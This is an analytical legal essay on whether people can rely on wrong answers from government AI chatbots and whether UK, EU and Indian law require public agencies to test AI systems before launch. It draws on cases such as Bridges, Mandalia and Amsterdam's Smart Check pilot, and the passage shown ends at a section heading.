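Suppose K reports her son's apprenticeship to DWP, as she did in real life, and DWP keeps paying. Instead of asking staff, she asks GOV.UK Chat four times whether a parent still gets the extra amount for a 17-year-old on an apprenticeship, and it says yes each time. She takes screenshots and spends the money on the household. Eighteen months later DWP demands £8,623.20. To apply Indian and EU law, assume a local agency runs a similar chatbot with the same warnings and has the same choice about recovering the money.

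#### UK law

K would probably lose if she relied on the chatbot's answers alone. The warning is the weakest point in her case, because a court could easily treat it as a relevant qualification. The answers also came from GDS and described a general rule, whereas in the real case DWP had confirmed her own award.

She could add that DWP kept paying her after she told it about the apprenticeship. Those payments came from the right department and concerned her own claim, but it is unclear whether payments alone are enough to establish an expectation in English law. If she did establish one that the court was prepared to protect, it would be an "absolute defence" to recovery (CPAG, 2025).

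Her safer argument, which also succeeded in the real case, is that when she asks DWP to waive the debt, it must properly consider how the overpayment arose and whether she acted in good faith. The four screenshots are good evidence of both. If DWP ignored them and refused, a court could set aside the refusal, although DWP could then refuse again with better reasons.

#### Indian law

Promissory estoppel would probably fail. K changed her position by spending the money, but an answer about what the rules allow is not clearly a promise about what the state will do. Judges in Delhi refused to enforce a chief minister's press conference promise to pay poor tenants' rent because no formal document supported it. K has no such document either, and this is her weakest point, since a chatbot's reply is less formal than a press conference and comes with a warning.

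She has a stronger argument under Article 14. She was already receiving the benefit, so she could argue that she legitimately expected to keep it, and that the state must show evidence of a public interest in taking it back. Recovering public money is an obvious public interest. A court might still find it arbitrary for the state to ignore its own part in the mistake, but it would more likely order a fresh decision than cancel the debt.

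#### EU law

K's claim under the EU test would fail at the outset if the money were a benefit like universal credit, which national law governs. If she were a farmer and the money were an EU subsidy, the test would apply. The four answers she received were precise and consistent, but the warning that any answer may be wrong makes it hard to call them unconditional, as the test requires.

K's weakest point is that the answers contradicted the legislation, and she would probably lose for that reason even without the warning. Sense, the Dutch pig farm, could not get its subsidy for the same reason. Sense wanted a new payment and K wants to keep an old one, but the court's reasoning would probably count against her too. She might still get damages under national law if she could prove a loss.

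#### The European Convention

K's best chance is under the Convention. As in *Čakarević*, her protected expectation would come from the agency's own award and the 18 months of payments, so she would not need to show that the chatbot's answer counted as DWP's. She had disclosed the apprenticeship, DWP had made the mistake and she had spent the money on living costs.

K's weakest point is hardship. Čakarević had no income, while K had a job, and DWP could argue that deductions of about £50 a month were a fair compromise. K would answer that her health was poor and that she would be repaying for years because of a mistake she did not make. She could well win, though the court would have to look closely at her finances.

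The chatbot's answers would help K show that she acted in good faith and had no reason to suspect an error. DWP could reply that she was warned to check them, but Čakarević won without having checked anything. It would harm K more if even one of the four replies had correctly mentioned the apprenticeship rule, because DWP could argue that from then on she should have known the payments were wrong.

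## Can a doctrine about past statements require checks before launch?

K won because of what DWP staff had already told her. Nobody has yet received an answer from a system that has not launched, so there is no statement for a court to enforce. Someone who wants reliance to support a duty to test has to argue roughly as follows:

1. The government invites people to act on what a system produces, as it did when it launched GOV.UK Chat.
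2. It can foresee that some answers will be wrong, because its own tests find mistakes.
3. When someone acts on a wrong answer, either that person or the public purse has to bear the loss.
4. The agency chose the system and can look for its faults in advance, which users cannot do.
5. The agency must therefore check the system before it invites anyone to rely on it.

Steps 1 to 4 are fairly safe, but step 5 does not legally follow from them. The government could launch without testing, wait for complaints and accept the whole loss by paying refunds.

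The courts' remedies leave the same gap. Mrs Justice Steyn held that DWP could not fairly recover K's debt, but K's expectation did not oblige DWP to find out why its staff kept giving the same wrong answer. Claimants also have to show that a policy concerned them in particular. According to *Resiling From Legitimate Expectations*, neither the individuals nor the solicitors who sued in *Niazi* had the expectations they claimed. People who have not yet used a chatbot would find this even harder to show.

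*The Multiple Doctrines of Legitimate Expectations*, an article by the legal scholar Rebecca Williams, describes a Hong Kong case about people who had applied for judicial review over their right to live there. The government asked them to take no further action and promised to follow the result of a test case. It sent some of them postcards and made announcements in the media. When it broke its promise, the Court of Final Appeal protected those who had received postcards but not those who had only believed the announcements. The launch of a chatbot resembles the announcements, and a parent receives anything like a postcard only after the launch.

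### If the agency had to absorb its mistakes

If the law stopped agencies from reclaiming money that people had spent in good faith because of a wrong answer, mistakes would cost the agencies money. Agencies would then have a reason to find mistakes early.

The following figures are invented. A benefits chatbot answers a million questions a year, and 10% of its answers are flawed. One flawed answer in fifty leads someone to keep and spend an average of £650 they were not entitled to. That adds up to £1.3 million a year across 2,000 people. A testing programme costing £400,000 would halve the number of flawed answers.

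| Invented example, first year | Agency recovers nothing | Agency recovers 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's losses without testing | £1,300,000 | £130,000 |
| Agency's losses with testing | £650,000 | £65,000 |
| Cost of testing | £400,000 | £400,000 |
| Agency's gain or loss from testing | gains £250,000 | loses £335,000 |
| Households' gain from testing | none | £585,000 |

Testing has a net benefit of £250,000 overall in both columns, but the agency itself benefits only if it cannot recover the money. If it can, it spends £400,000 to save itself £65,000, and most of the benefit goes to people who will never know they avoided a debt. In this example, the agency recoups the cost of testing within a year only if it absorbs at least 62% of the losses.

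DWP is far from that. If the invented agency waived debts as rarely as DWP did in 2020/21, it would write off about £39 of its £1.3 million. The real incentive is somewhat stronger because collecting debts costs money and some people never repay, but it is still weak.

The cost argument therefore depends on a rule that the UK does not have for universal credit. The European Convention prevents recovery only when it would place an excessive burden on the person. Parliament could create a stronger incentive by restoring the protection claimants had under the older benefits, but a court could not do so while section 71ZB stands.

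Even a complete ban on recovery would give an agency that tested only to protect its budget no reason to look for mistakes that cost claimants money. If a chatbot wrongly told parents that they could not get the extra amount for a child, some would not claim it, and the agency would save money. Small services would have little reason to test at all. Under the same assumptions, a council chatbot that answers 20,000 questions a year would cause losses of £26,000, far too little to justify a £400,000 programme.

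### Holding an agency to its own testing policy

The law is more promising where the government has already said how it will behave. In February 2012 an Indian student called Mandalia applied to extend his UK visa to study accountancy. He had to show that he had held £5,400 for 28 consecutive days. His bank statement covered only 22 of them, although his balance never fell below £11,000. The UK Border Agency refused the application without asking for the missing pages. The agency had instructed its caseworkers to request bank statements missing from a series and to give applicants the benefit of the doubt. Mandalia learned of the instruction only after losing his first appeal.

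Mandalia won his case in the UK Supreme Court, *Mandalia v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2015). Lord Wilson thought it strained to say that someone had an expectation based on a document he had never heard of. He relied instead on a separate principle from Lord Justice Laws's judgment in *Nadarajah*, that an agency must honour its promises and practices about how it will act "unless there is good reason not to do so". In *Lumba* (2011), Lord Dyson had described a basic right to have one's case considered under whatever lawful policy the government has adopted.

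Under this principle, a claimant does not need to prove reliance, or even to have known about the policy. Lord Wilson also thought legitimate expectation a poor fit for guidance that one public body writes for another. Much of the government's guidance on AI is of this kind. Judges decide for themselves what a policy means, so an agency cannot win just by offering a convenient reading of its own document.

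#### Is the AI Playbook firm enough?

The *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (UK Government, 2025) sets out ten principles for departments. Its most relevant sentence is "You should fully test the product before deployment". This follows a passage about chatbots and other tools whose answers nobody can review in real time, so it clearly covers a service like GOV.UK Chat.

The word "should" makes the testing principle harder to enforce. In the same principles, the government used "must" for lawful use, security and the publication of certain records about algorithms, and a judge would probably treat the difference as deliberate. An agency that did no testing and could give no reason would still be legally vulnerable, because it would have ignored an instruction. An agency that did some testing would be much safer, since the principle does not define "fully" or set a pass mark.

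Other guidance has similar limits. The UK Government's *Using artificial intelligence (AI) in services* says teams "must" use AI in ways that are safe for users, but this is very general. The Cross-Government Testing Community's *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* offers a "minimum baseline" of testing that departments may adapt to their needs. Sales reports that some academics doubt public authorities will follow such guidance when budgets are tight and nobody enforces it.

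The firmest wording concerns publication. The UK Government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires central government to publish records of tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about them. The policy gives public chatbots as an example, and the requirement starts at the pilot stage. The records focus partly on "the steps taken to ensure that a tool is appropriate", so a department that had done no testing would have little to report.

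Even this requirement is flexible. Under the UK Government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), a department can show how it plans to publish a record instead of publishing one. If it seeks spending approval and admits that it does not meet the commitment, it must explain why, but it does not automatically lose the money.

#### Which policies courts enforce

Courts do not enforce everything that the government calls a policy. Campaigners argued in the High Court (2022) that officials and ministers broke government policies on keeping records by using messaging apps that can delete messages automatically. Local Government Lawyer reports that Lord Justice Singh rejected the claims partly because such policies "do not concern the exercise of public powers". The Court of Appeal agreed that the eight policies it considered were unenforceable, as the barrister Lewis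 (2023) explains.

A testing policy falls somewhere between those policies and Mandalia's. It governs how a department builds software, which looks like an internal matter, but the software may affect someone's income. A claimant would have the best chance if the system helped to decide her benefit, because she could argue that DWP had used a statutory power in a way its own policy ruled out. Someone who had only asked GOV.UK Chat a question would struggle to identify any public power that the government had used on her. Publication rules raise a further difficulty because they too concern record-keeping, although they are meant to inform the people whom the tools affect.

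An agency can also defend itself by showing a good reason for departing from its policy. *Security, the Sussexes and Sir Geoffrey’s Judgments on the Duty to Follow Policies* (Luo, 2025) discusses Prince Harry's unsuccessful 2025 challenge to his UK security arrangements, in which the duty to follow policies was the central issue. An agency facing an emergency, such as a sudden flood of claims in a pandemic, would have a better reason than most for launching a system early.

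A specific promise to the public would be stronger than general guidance. In *Greenpeace*, the government had promised in a White Paper to hold the "fullest public consultation" before changing its nuclear power policy, and the court held it to that. If a minister promised that no benefits chatbot would launch until outside testers had published their results, campaigners could make a similar argument before the launch, without needing to find a parent who had already lost money.

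But the government can change its policies. For applications made from September 2012, the Home Office withdrew the instruction that had helped Mandalia and replaced it with a rule that seemed to give caseworkers much less flexibility. If a duty to test came only from a policy, the government could remove it in the same way.

### Can an untested launch be unlawful in itself?

A court can review the decision to launch a system. Under the principle from the *Tameside* case, officials must take reasonable steps to obtain the information they need before they decide. Sales suggests in his lecture to government lawyers that this could require an authority to examine the risk of bias in a system it chooses to use. The same reasoning could cover accuracy, because an official deciding whether to approve a benefits chatbot needs to know how often it is wrong.

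This would be a duty to check before launch, but probably not a demanding one. Courts generally let the agency decide how much enquiry is enough, and intervene only if no reasonable agency would have been satisfied. GDS would easily meet this standard because of its long public pilots of GOV.UK Chat. An agency that ran a short trial, found 75% accuracy and launched anyway might also meet it, because it would have known the risk it was taking.

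A claimant might instead challenge the quality of the test. Courts already consider expert evidence relevant when someone alleges that a decision involved a "serious technical error", and Sales expects challenges to automated systems to fit this category. For example, if an agency tested a chatbot only on questions its staff had written in official language, then cited the high score as proof that the chatbot would understand claimants, an expert could explain why that does not follow.

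It is harder to have a whole system declared unlawful because it makes too many mistakes. In the 2021 case *A*, the Supreme Court held that a policy is unlawful if it is clear from the outset that it will lead to unlawful treatment in a material and identifiable number of cases. It rejected a looser test of unacceptable risk, because nothing in the law defines which risks are unacceptable. Robodebt would probably have failed the Supreme Court's test, since its averaging rule was bound to produce unlawful debts, but a chatbot whose errors are scattered and hard to predict would probably pass.

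Separately, an agency is liable for carelessness only if it owes a duty of care, and whether it owes one for a chatbot remains an open question in England. If English courts did recognise such a duty, an agency would need test results as evidence that it had been careful. Claimants still could not sue until they had suffered a loss.

#### Learning from other people's cases

A judgment about one launch can still influence the next. Sales expects lawyers and officials to write the principles of decided cases into their policies, and agencies to build them into the systems they adopt. *Bridges*, the facial recognition case, could influence later launches in this way, though the court based its ruling about testing on equality law.

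This kind of learning depends on court judgments, and there are few. Tomlinson and Thomas (2025), in *Judicial Review of AI in UK Government*, identify two risks that result. Public bodies may spread systems they later realise are unlawful. Systems of doubtful legality may also become so embedded that courts are in an "invidious position" by the time a case reaches them. A judge who would have stopped a pilot may hesitate to switch off a system that pays millions of people.

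Sales had difficulty finding a case in which a court granted relief that it expected to cause chaos. He suggests that courts could give an agency time to repair a flawed system that generally works instead of making the agency scrap it. That is sensible once people depend on the system, but an agency then has less to fear from a court if it launches quickly and the system becomes hard to remove, so checks before launch matter more.

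### Why the law protects expectations

Whether reliance should create a duty to test depends partly on why courts protect expectations. UK courts have never settled why, and the competing theories lead to different conclusions about the duty.

One theory is based on the loss people suffer when they rely on an official's word. Rebecca Williams comes close to it in her account of expectations that resemble contracts, in which an authority persuades someone to do something she does not want to do and then breaks its promise. Mrs Coughlan's move to Mardon House is the model. Someone could argue that the government similarly persuades people to give up the helpline for a chatbot, but the agency would then owe a duty only to the people it persuaded, not to those who have not yet asked a question.

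Farrah Ahmed and Adam Perry base the doctrine on rules. They argue that an agency can lay down a rule for itself through a promise, a practice or a policy, and that courts hold the agency to that rule. This account fits *Mandalia* well, because a rule covers everyone in its scope whether or not they know about it. It would support a general duty to test, but only for an agency that had committed itself to testing.

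Lord Justice Laws based his principle in *Nadarajah* on good administration, which requires public bodies to deal "straightforwardly and consistently with the public". An agency that gives the public answers it has made no effort to check is arguably not dealing with them straightforwardly. But good administration could also require almost any other sensible practice. The legal scholar Mark Elliott calls notions such as good administration and fairness "superficially attractive but ultimately rather empty".

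Christopher Forsyth prefers to base the doctrine on trust, because good government depends on people believing what officials tell them. Benny Tai, writing about Hong Kong, pointed out that if trust is what matters, a broken promise to a million people should count for more than a broken promise to one, yet courts protect small groups more readily.

In *Reimagining the Trust Conception of Legitimate Expectations*, Vitale (2025) argues that the law should aim to make officials trustworthy rather than to produce as much trust as possible. People who trust an official expect goodwill and competence, including a real effort not to promise too much. The number of people who heard the promise does not affect whether the official deserved their trust.

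Vitale's theory best supports a duty owed to everyone. An agency that calls an untested chatbot reliable has promised too much to all its users, including those who happen to get correct answers. But Vitale writes about promises that officials have already made, and his argument would have to be extended to cover testing. The Court of Appeal has mentioned trust in several cases as a reason to protect expectations, but it has not suggested that trust requires officials to test anything.

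### Objections to a duty to test

Agencies might respond to such a duty by offering less help or adding more disclaimers. GOV.UK Chat already has a disclaimer, even though no court has ordered GDS to test the chatbot. Disclaimers would also be a poor defence to a duty to test, because a warning that answers may be wrong does not show that anyone looked for the errors. Withdrawing help is a more serious worry, since someone who cannot get through to a helpline may be better off with a chatbot that is right nine times out of ten than with nothing. This supports requiring agencies to test and act on the results, rather than letting them skip testing. It also counts against a fixed pass mark that ignores what people would use instead.

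Judges are also poorly placed to assess software. Judicial review relies on written evidence, with little expert testimony and no routine disclosure of documents, and the Supreme Court warned in *A* against asking courts to do statistical exercises. But a judge can ask whether an agency tested the system, on which questions, and whether the person who approved the launch saw the results, without deciding whether 90% accuracy is good enough.

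Sales would make those questions easier to answer. Where there are signs of a wider fault, he would shift the burden to the authority to explain how its system works. He would also apply the authority's duty to be candid before a claim begins, and be more willing to extend the three-month time limit. He mentions that systemic problems could be referred to a commission of technical experts.

Public money is limited, so whatever an agency spends on honouring mistaken answers is unavailable for other uses. Rebecca Williams makes this point about *Coughlan*, where the court gave weight to the likelihood that keeping the promise would cost the health authority only money. This is a strong objection to letting everyone keep every overpayment, but a weaker one to testing, because one round of tests can prevent the same mistake in thousands of cases.

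Williams adds that breaking promises harms the authority itself, because it finds the public harder to manage when people cannot rely on its word. After the Hong Kong ruling, people there had reason to believe a postcard but not an announcement. The UK government wants its chatbot to reduce calls to its helplines, but people who do not believe the chatbot will keep calling.

Finally, reliance is hard to prove, especially when it consists of something a person did not do. Williams suggests that in contract-like cases the authority should have to prove that the claimant did not know of the promise or would have acted the same way without it. That would help a parent with a screenshot. A duty that applied before launch would avoid the problem, because it would not depend on what any particular person had done. But it would fall outside the law of reliance, so anyone asking a court to enforce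 it would need another legal basis, such as a published policy, *Tameside* or a statute.

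## What testing must an agency do before it deploys an AI system?

UK public bodies must already consider whether a system might discriminate before they use it. From December 2027, EU benefits agencies will have to do more, including writing an assessment of how a high-risk AI system could harm people. India has principles for AI, but no law that makes an agency test a system before launch. None of the three sets a minimum level of accuracy.

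### The UK duty to look for bias

South Wales Police used live facial recognition at about 50 public events between May 2017 and April 2019. Software compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people, and gave each comparison a similarity score. If the score was high enough, an officer looked at both pictures and decided whether to act. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, argued that the force had breached the public sector equality duty.

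The High Court rejected that argument because nothing suggested that this software was biased. The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). The judges thought the High Court had "put the cart before the horse", since the duty exists to make public bodies find out whether there is bias. A public body must take reasonable steps to learn how a policy might affect people of different races and sexes, and the force had never done so, either directly or through independent verification.

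The force pointed out that an officer always checked a match before anyone acted on it. The judges replied that people also make mistakes when they identify strangers, and that the check gave the force no information about bias in the software.

The force also relied on an officer's analysis of 290 alerts, of which 208 were false: 124 for men and 84 for women. He saw no sign of bias, but he did not know how many men and women had walked past the cameras, because the system deleted the data of people it did not match. Depending on those numbers, the same alerts could show bias against either sex. If 200,000 people had passed and half were women, the software would have wrongly flagged 0.08% of the women and 0.12% of the men. If only 50,000 of them were women, the rates would have been 0.17% for women and 0.08% for men.

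The supplier said it had trained the system on roughly equal numbers of male and female faces, but kept the details confidential. The judges understood the commercial reason for confidentiality, but held that a public body cannot delegate its equality duty to a supplier. An agency that buys a system therefore needs a contract that lets it test the system or have someone else do so.

The force was still running a trial, but the duty applies before and during a trial, and the judges thought it could matter even more at that stage. Anyone with a sufficient interest can enforce the duty through judicial review, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission can act against a public body that breaches it.

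The duty governs the agency's process, so an agency can comply and still launch a system that makes many mistakes. The Court of Appeal declared that the force had acted unlawfully but did not order a particular test. For a benefits chatbot, the duty would require the agency to consider whether disabled people or people from other countries get worse answers. The duty gives claimants little help if the chatbot is equally unreliable for everyone.

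Data protection law separately requires a police force to assess the risks to people's rights, and plan how to address them, before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to put those rights at high risk. Other UK and EU agencies have a similar duty, which data protection regulators enforce. The judges found the force's assessment inadequate too, because it was based on the mistaken assumption that the use of the cameras had a sufficient legal basis.

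### Faulty rules and reasonable inquiries

*Johnson* concerned wages that arrived early because of a weekend. Two payments could fall in one monthly assessment period for universal credit and none in the next. A test using an ordinary calendar would have revealed this mistake.

Suppose a claimant earns £1,000 a month and could receive up to £1,000 in benefit. She can earn £300 before her benefit is reduced, and it then falls by 55p for each further pound, so she normally receives £615 a month. When two wages fall into one assessment period, she receives only £65 that month and £1,000 the next. Over the two months she loses £165, because she can use her £300 allowance only once.

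Meers's *Fatally upsetting the computer* attributes the problem to the design of the universal credit computer system. Lady Justice Rose rejected DWP's argument about automation, noting that DWP had already changed the system many times. According to *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), a report by the law reform charity JUSTICE, she also pointed out that pilots exist to reveal problems before a wider launch. She called the case "one of the rare instances" in which refusing to fix such a problem was irrational, as quoted by the claimants' solicitors, Leigh Day (2020).

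The judgment prevents an agency from defending an irrational rule by saying that its software needs the rule, but it did not create a duty to test. Claimants can enforce it through judicial review, but only once the rule exists, and usually after it has cost them money. DWP did not appeal. According to Hansard's *Universal Credit* (2020), a minister told Parliament that DWP knew of about 1,000 affected claimants who had disputed their earnings, but that others were hard to identify. DWP later changed the regulations to correct such cases when someone reports them, so a claimant who does not notice the problem may still lose out.

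The *Tameside* duty of reasonable inquiry can apply before an agency launches an AI system. It comes from a 1976 case in which the education secretary ordered a newly elected council to carry out its predecessor's plan to reorganise schools. The House of Lords held that he lacked adequate grounds for finding that the council was acting unreasonably.

When an official approves an AI system, they must have the relevant information, including how its errors affect people. An affected person can challenge the approval by judicial review. Courts examine compliance with the equality duty more closely than an agency's choice of how much to investigate, so a claimant who can show a risk of discrimination has a better chance than one who can show only that the system is inaccurate.

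The *AI Playbook*'s instruction to test fully covers accuracy more directly than either legal duty, but no regulator enforces it.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats an AI system as high-risk if a public authority uses it to assess who qualifies for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, stop or reclaim them. Before anyone uses the system, its *provider*, which develops it or has it developed, must test it against measures and thresholds set in advance. The provider must also examine the training data for bias and state how accurate the system is. For benefits systems, the provider certifies its own compliance without outside approval. A city that builds its own system is both the provider and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it.

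Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, and make sure that any input data they control suits the system's purpose. They must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk. Public authorities may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's public database. These duties do not require the agency to repeat the provider's tests.

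Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies to complete a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use most high-risk systems. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who it will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that agencies must update the assessment when these details change. They must also send the results to the national *market surveillance authority*, the regulator that enforces the Act.

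An agency could complete this assessment without ever running the system. The assessment might still have helped in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, because a careful answer about possible harm would have had to cover the repayment rule as well as the model.

People can complain to the regulator about breaches. The 2024 text sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of Article 26, but not for breaches of Article 27. Each country decides whether its public authorities can be fined.

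These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the group of systems that includes public benefits, as the law firm Steptoe explains. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to countries' slowness in setting up the bodies needed for compliance. An agency that launches a benefits model in November 2027 will not have to complete an Article 27 assessment first. The 2024 text gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply.

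The same amendments make testing for bias easier. An agency needs data on ethnicity to compare error rates by ethnicity, but the Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use such sensitive data to find and correct bias. The amendments extend that permission to deployers and to other AI systems, in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary.

Some systems fall outside the high-risk rules. The Act's definition of AI covers a system that "infers" how to produce its output, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* page. Robodebt's averaging was a fixed calculation written by people, so the Act would probably not have applied to it. A chatbot that only explains published guidance is probably not high-risk either, although the Act's transparency rules cover it.

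### India's guidelines and binding rules

The *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which India's electronics and IT ministry published in November 2025, do not require an agency to test an AI system before launch, and citizens cannot enforce them in court. They set out seven principles, including fairness and "innovation over restraint", and conclude that India does not need a separate AI law for now and can rely on existing laws and voluntary measures.

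The rules that bind agencies are older and more general. Article 14 of the Constitution and the central government's rules on verifying ration cards protect a household when an agency makes a decision about it, but neither requires a state to measure how often its software matches people to the wrong records before using the results.

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 comes closer to requiring testing. An organisation that is likely to use personal data to make a decision about someone must ensure that the data is complete, accurate and consistent. Telangana would have struggled to meet that standard when its software linked Bismillah Bee's family to another man's car. Organisations that the central government designates as significant must also carry out yearly impact assessments and audits, and check that their algorithms are unlikely to put people's rights at risk.

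Under rules published in November 2025, these duties begin in May 2027. The Data Protection Board can impose penalties, but the money goes to the government, so a family that lost its food would get none of it. The central government can also exempt state bodies on grounds such as security and public order. For now, families and campaigners must ask a court to intervene after the harm has happened, as Masood did.

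### Amsterdam's Smart Check trial

Amsterdam tested its welfare fraud model much more thoroughly than the law required, then abandoned it. The city's caseworkers screen each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began developing Smart Check, a model meant to flag fewer applications and choose them more accurately. The city hoped the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

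The model learned from 3,400 earlier investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). It scored each application using 15 pieces of information, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and flagged any that scored above 0.56. The developers left out gender, nationality and age. They also chose a type of model that lets staff see how each piece of information affects the score.

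#### Testing and correcting the model

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators reviewed the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Applicants without Dutch nationality were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants, and those with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

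The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. They had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

Whether a model is biased can depend on how one measures it. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by a group of investigative journalists, gives these results for the original model:

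| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those the model flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on every measure except the last. The measures conflict because the share of applications labelled as worth investigating differed between the groups, at about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch applicants, judging by the figures. When these rates differ, making the groups equal on one measure generally makes them unequal on another. The labels may also have been biased, since they came from earlier investigators and the city admitted they were partly subjective.

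Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted the groups to bear the burden of needless investigations equally. Neither UK equality law nor the AI Act specifies which measure an agency must use.

The developers then made the model give less weight to past applications from people with non-Western nationalities if investigators had found a problem, and more weight if they had not. This removed most of the difference by nationality but made the model less fair to parents.

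#### The live pilot

In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications, and this time investigators could act on the results. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that needed investigating. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men.

The model probably flagged extra applicants partly because about half of its training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flag only about 7% of applicants. A higher threshold could have reduced the flags, but Lighthouse Reports found the reversal in bias harder to explain. Accounts differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications separately. If they did not, the city could not directly compare their decisions with the model's during the pilot.

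In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

#### Was it a success?

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, did not think the results justified abandoning the model and wanted about 12 more months to improve it. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who advised the city, had called the project "fundamentally a bad idea". He objected to judging people by the past behaviour of others, and warned that correcting one bias could hide another, for example against migrant women. In March 2022, a council representing benefit recipients had asked the city to stop, arguing that the system was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

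Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that the city had gone back to caseworkers whom it had found to be biased in its own tests. Groot Wassink's decision prevented further harm from the model, but it did not help the women and Dutch nationals whom caseworkers wrongly flag.

Amsterdam's tests worked, because the city found the faults and stopped using the model. Rotterdam, by contrast, told journalists that it had never tested whether its fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Still, Amsterdam could have found the new bias without exposing applicants to investigations, by letting the corrected model score new applications while caseworkers made the decisions. The city's public record also remains misleading. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists the model as out of use but still describes it as fairer and more effective than staff,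 which is what the tests before the pilot had suggested.

### Six checks drawn from past failures

The failures in Australia, the Netherlands, India and the UK suggest six checks that an agency could make before launch:

1. A lawyer outside the project compares each rule in the system with the legislation and puts any doubts in writing to the person who approves the launch. This would have repeated the warning about Robodebt that never reached Cabinet.
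2. The agency runs the system on past cases whose correct outcome it has verified, including awkward ones such as early paydays and people with similar names. If a fault affects one case in 100, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one example. If it affects one in 1,000, the agency needs about 3,000. For a chatbot, benefits advisers could write the correct answers to questions in claimants' own words.
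3. The agency compares error rates between groups and also counts the people the system did not flag, which South Wales Police could not do. It should choose its measure of fairness beforehand and explain why. Reading the list of inputs is a cheap first step. van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that this could have revealed the biases in Rotterdam's model before launch.
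4. Staff follow a sample of cases to the final bill and count the people who would lose far more than their mistake justified. The Dutch tax authority could have found its repayment problem this way.
5. The system processes new cases for several months while officials decide them in the usual way, without seeing its output. Investigators then check a random sample of all the cases, including ones that neither the system nor the officials flagged.
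6. Before the trial begins, the agency writes down what result will make it stop, how many cases it needs, and who has the power to stop the project.

A small trial can make a fair system look biased or a biased one look fair. Suppose a pilot covers 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flags 80 men and 98 women. That gap is about the same size as Amsterdam's, but a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 15% of the time even if the system treated men and women alike. An agency that has not decided in advance how to respond can dismiss the gap as noise or treat it as proof of bias, depending on whether it likes the project.

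The law requires only some of these checks, as the table shows.

| Check before launch | UK | EU benefits systems classed as high-risk | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Past cases with verified outcomes | Not expressly; *Tameside* requires reasonable inquiry | Provider must test accuracy from December 2027, but can choose the method | Not required |
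| Error rates by group | Reasonable steps to look for bias required now; no set method | Provider must examine data for bias from December 2027 | Not required |
| Consequences for households | Required only as part of equality and data protection checks | Article 27 assessment from December 2027 | Not required |
| Live trial without effect | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Stopping rule set in advance | Not required | Not required, but Article 26 requires suspension if a serious risk appears, from December 2027 | Not required |

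## What must an agency tell the public about the system?

An agency can test a system thoroughly without telling anyone what it found. People outside the agency may want to know whether it uses AI at all, how often the system is wrong, why it reached a particular result, and what rules or code it follows. Different laws cover each kind of information, and they often require agencies to disclose it to different people.

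### Whether the agency uses AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty covers every user, whether or not the system is high-risk. The UK has no equivalent statute, although GOV.UK Chat tells its users they are dealing with AI.

AI is harder to notice when people deal with an official who uses it. Article 26(11) will require agencies to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make a decision about them. Had this duty applied in the Netherlands, the tax authority would have had to notify every parent its risk model scored, including those it never flagged. The duty starts in December 2027, like the others for high-risk systems.

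The Home Office has developed two generative AI tools for officials who decide asylum claims. One summarises the applicant's interview and the other searches for information about the applicant's country. According to *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion commissioned by the campaign group Open Rights Group, the Home Office does not show applicants the output and apparently does not tell them about the tools. Applicants who do not know about the summary cannot correct it. Data protection law requires a specific notice about automated decisions only where no human is meaningfully involved, and here an official makes the decision.

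In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reported in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that people often do not know AI is affecting their rights. It called for an AI Bill and a new regulator.

#### The UK transparency standard

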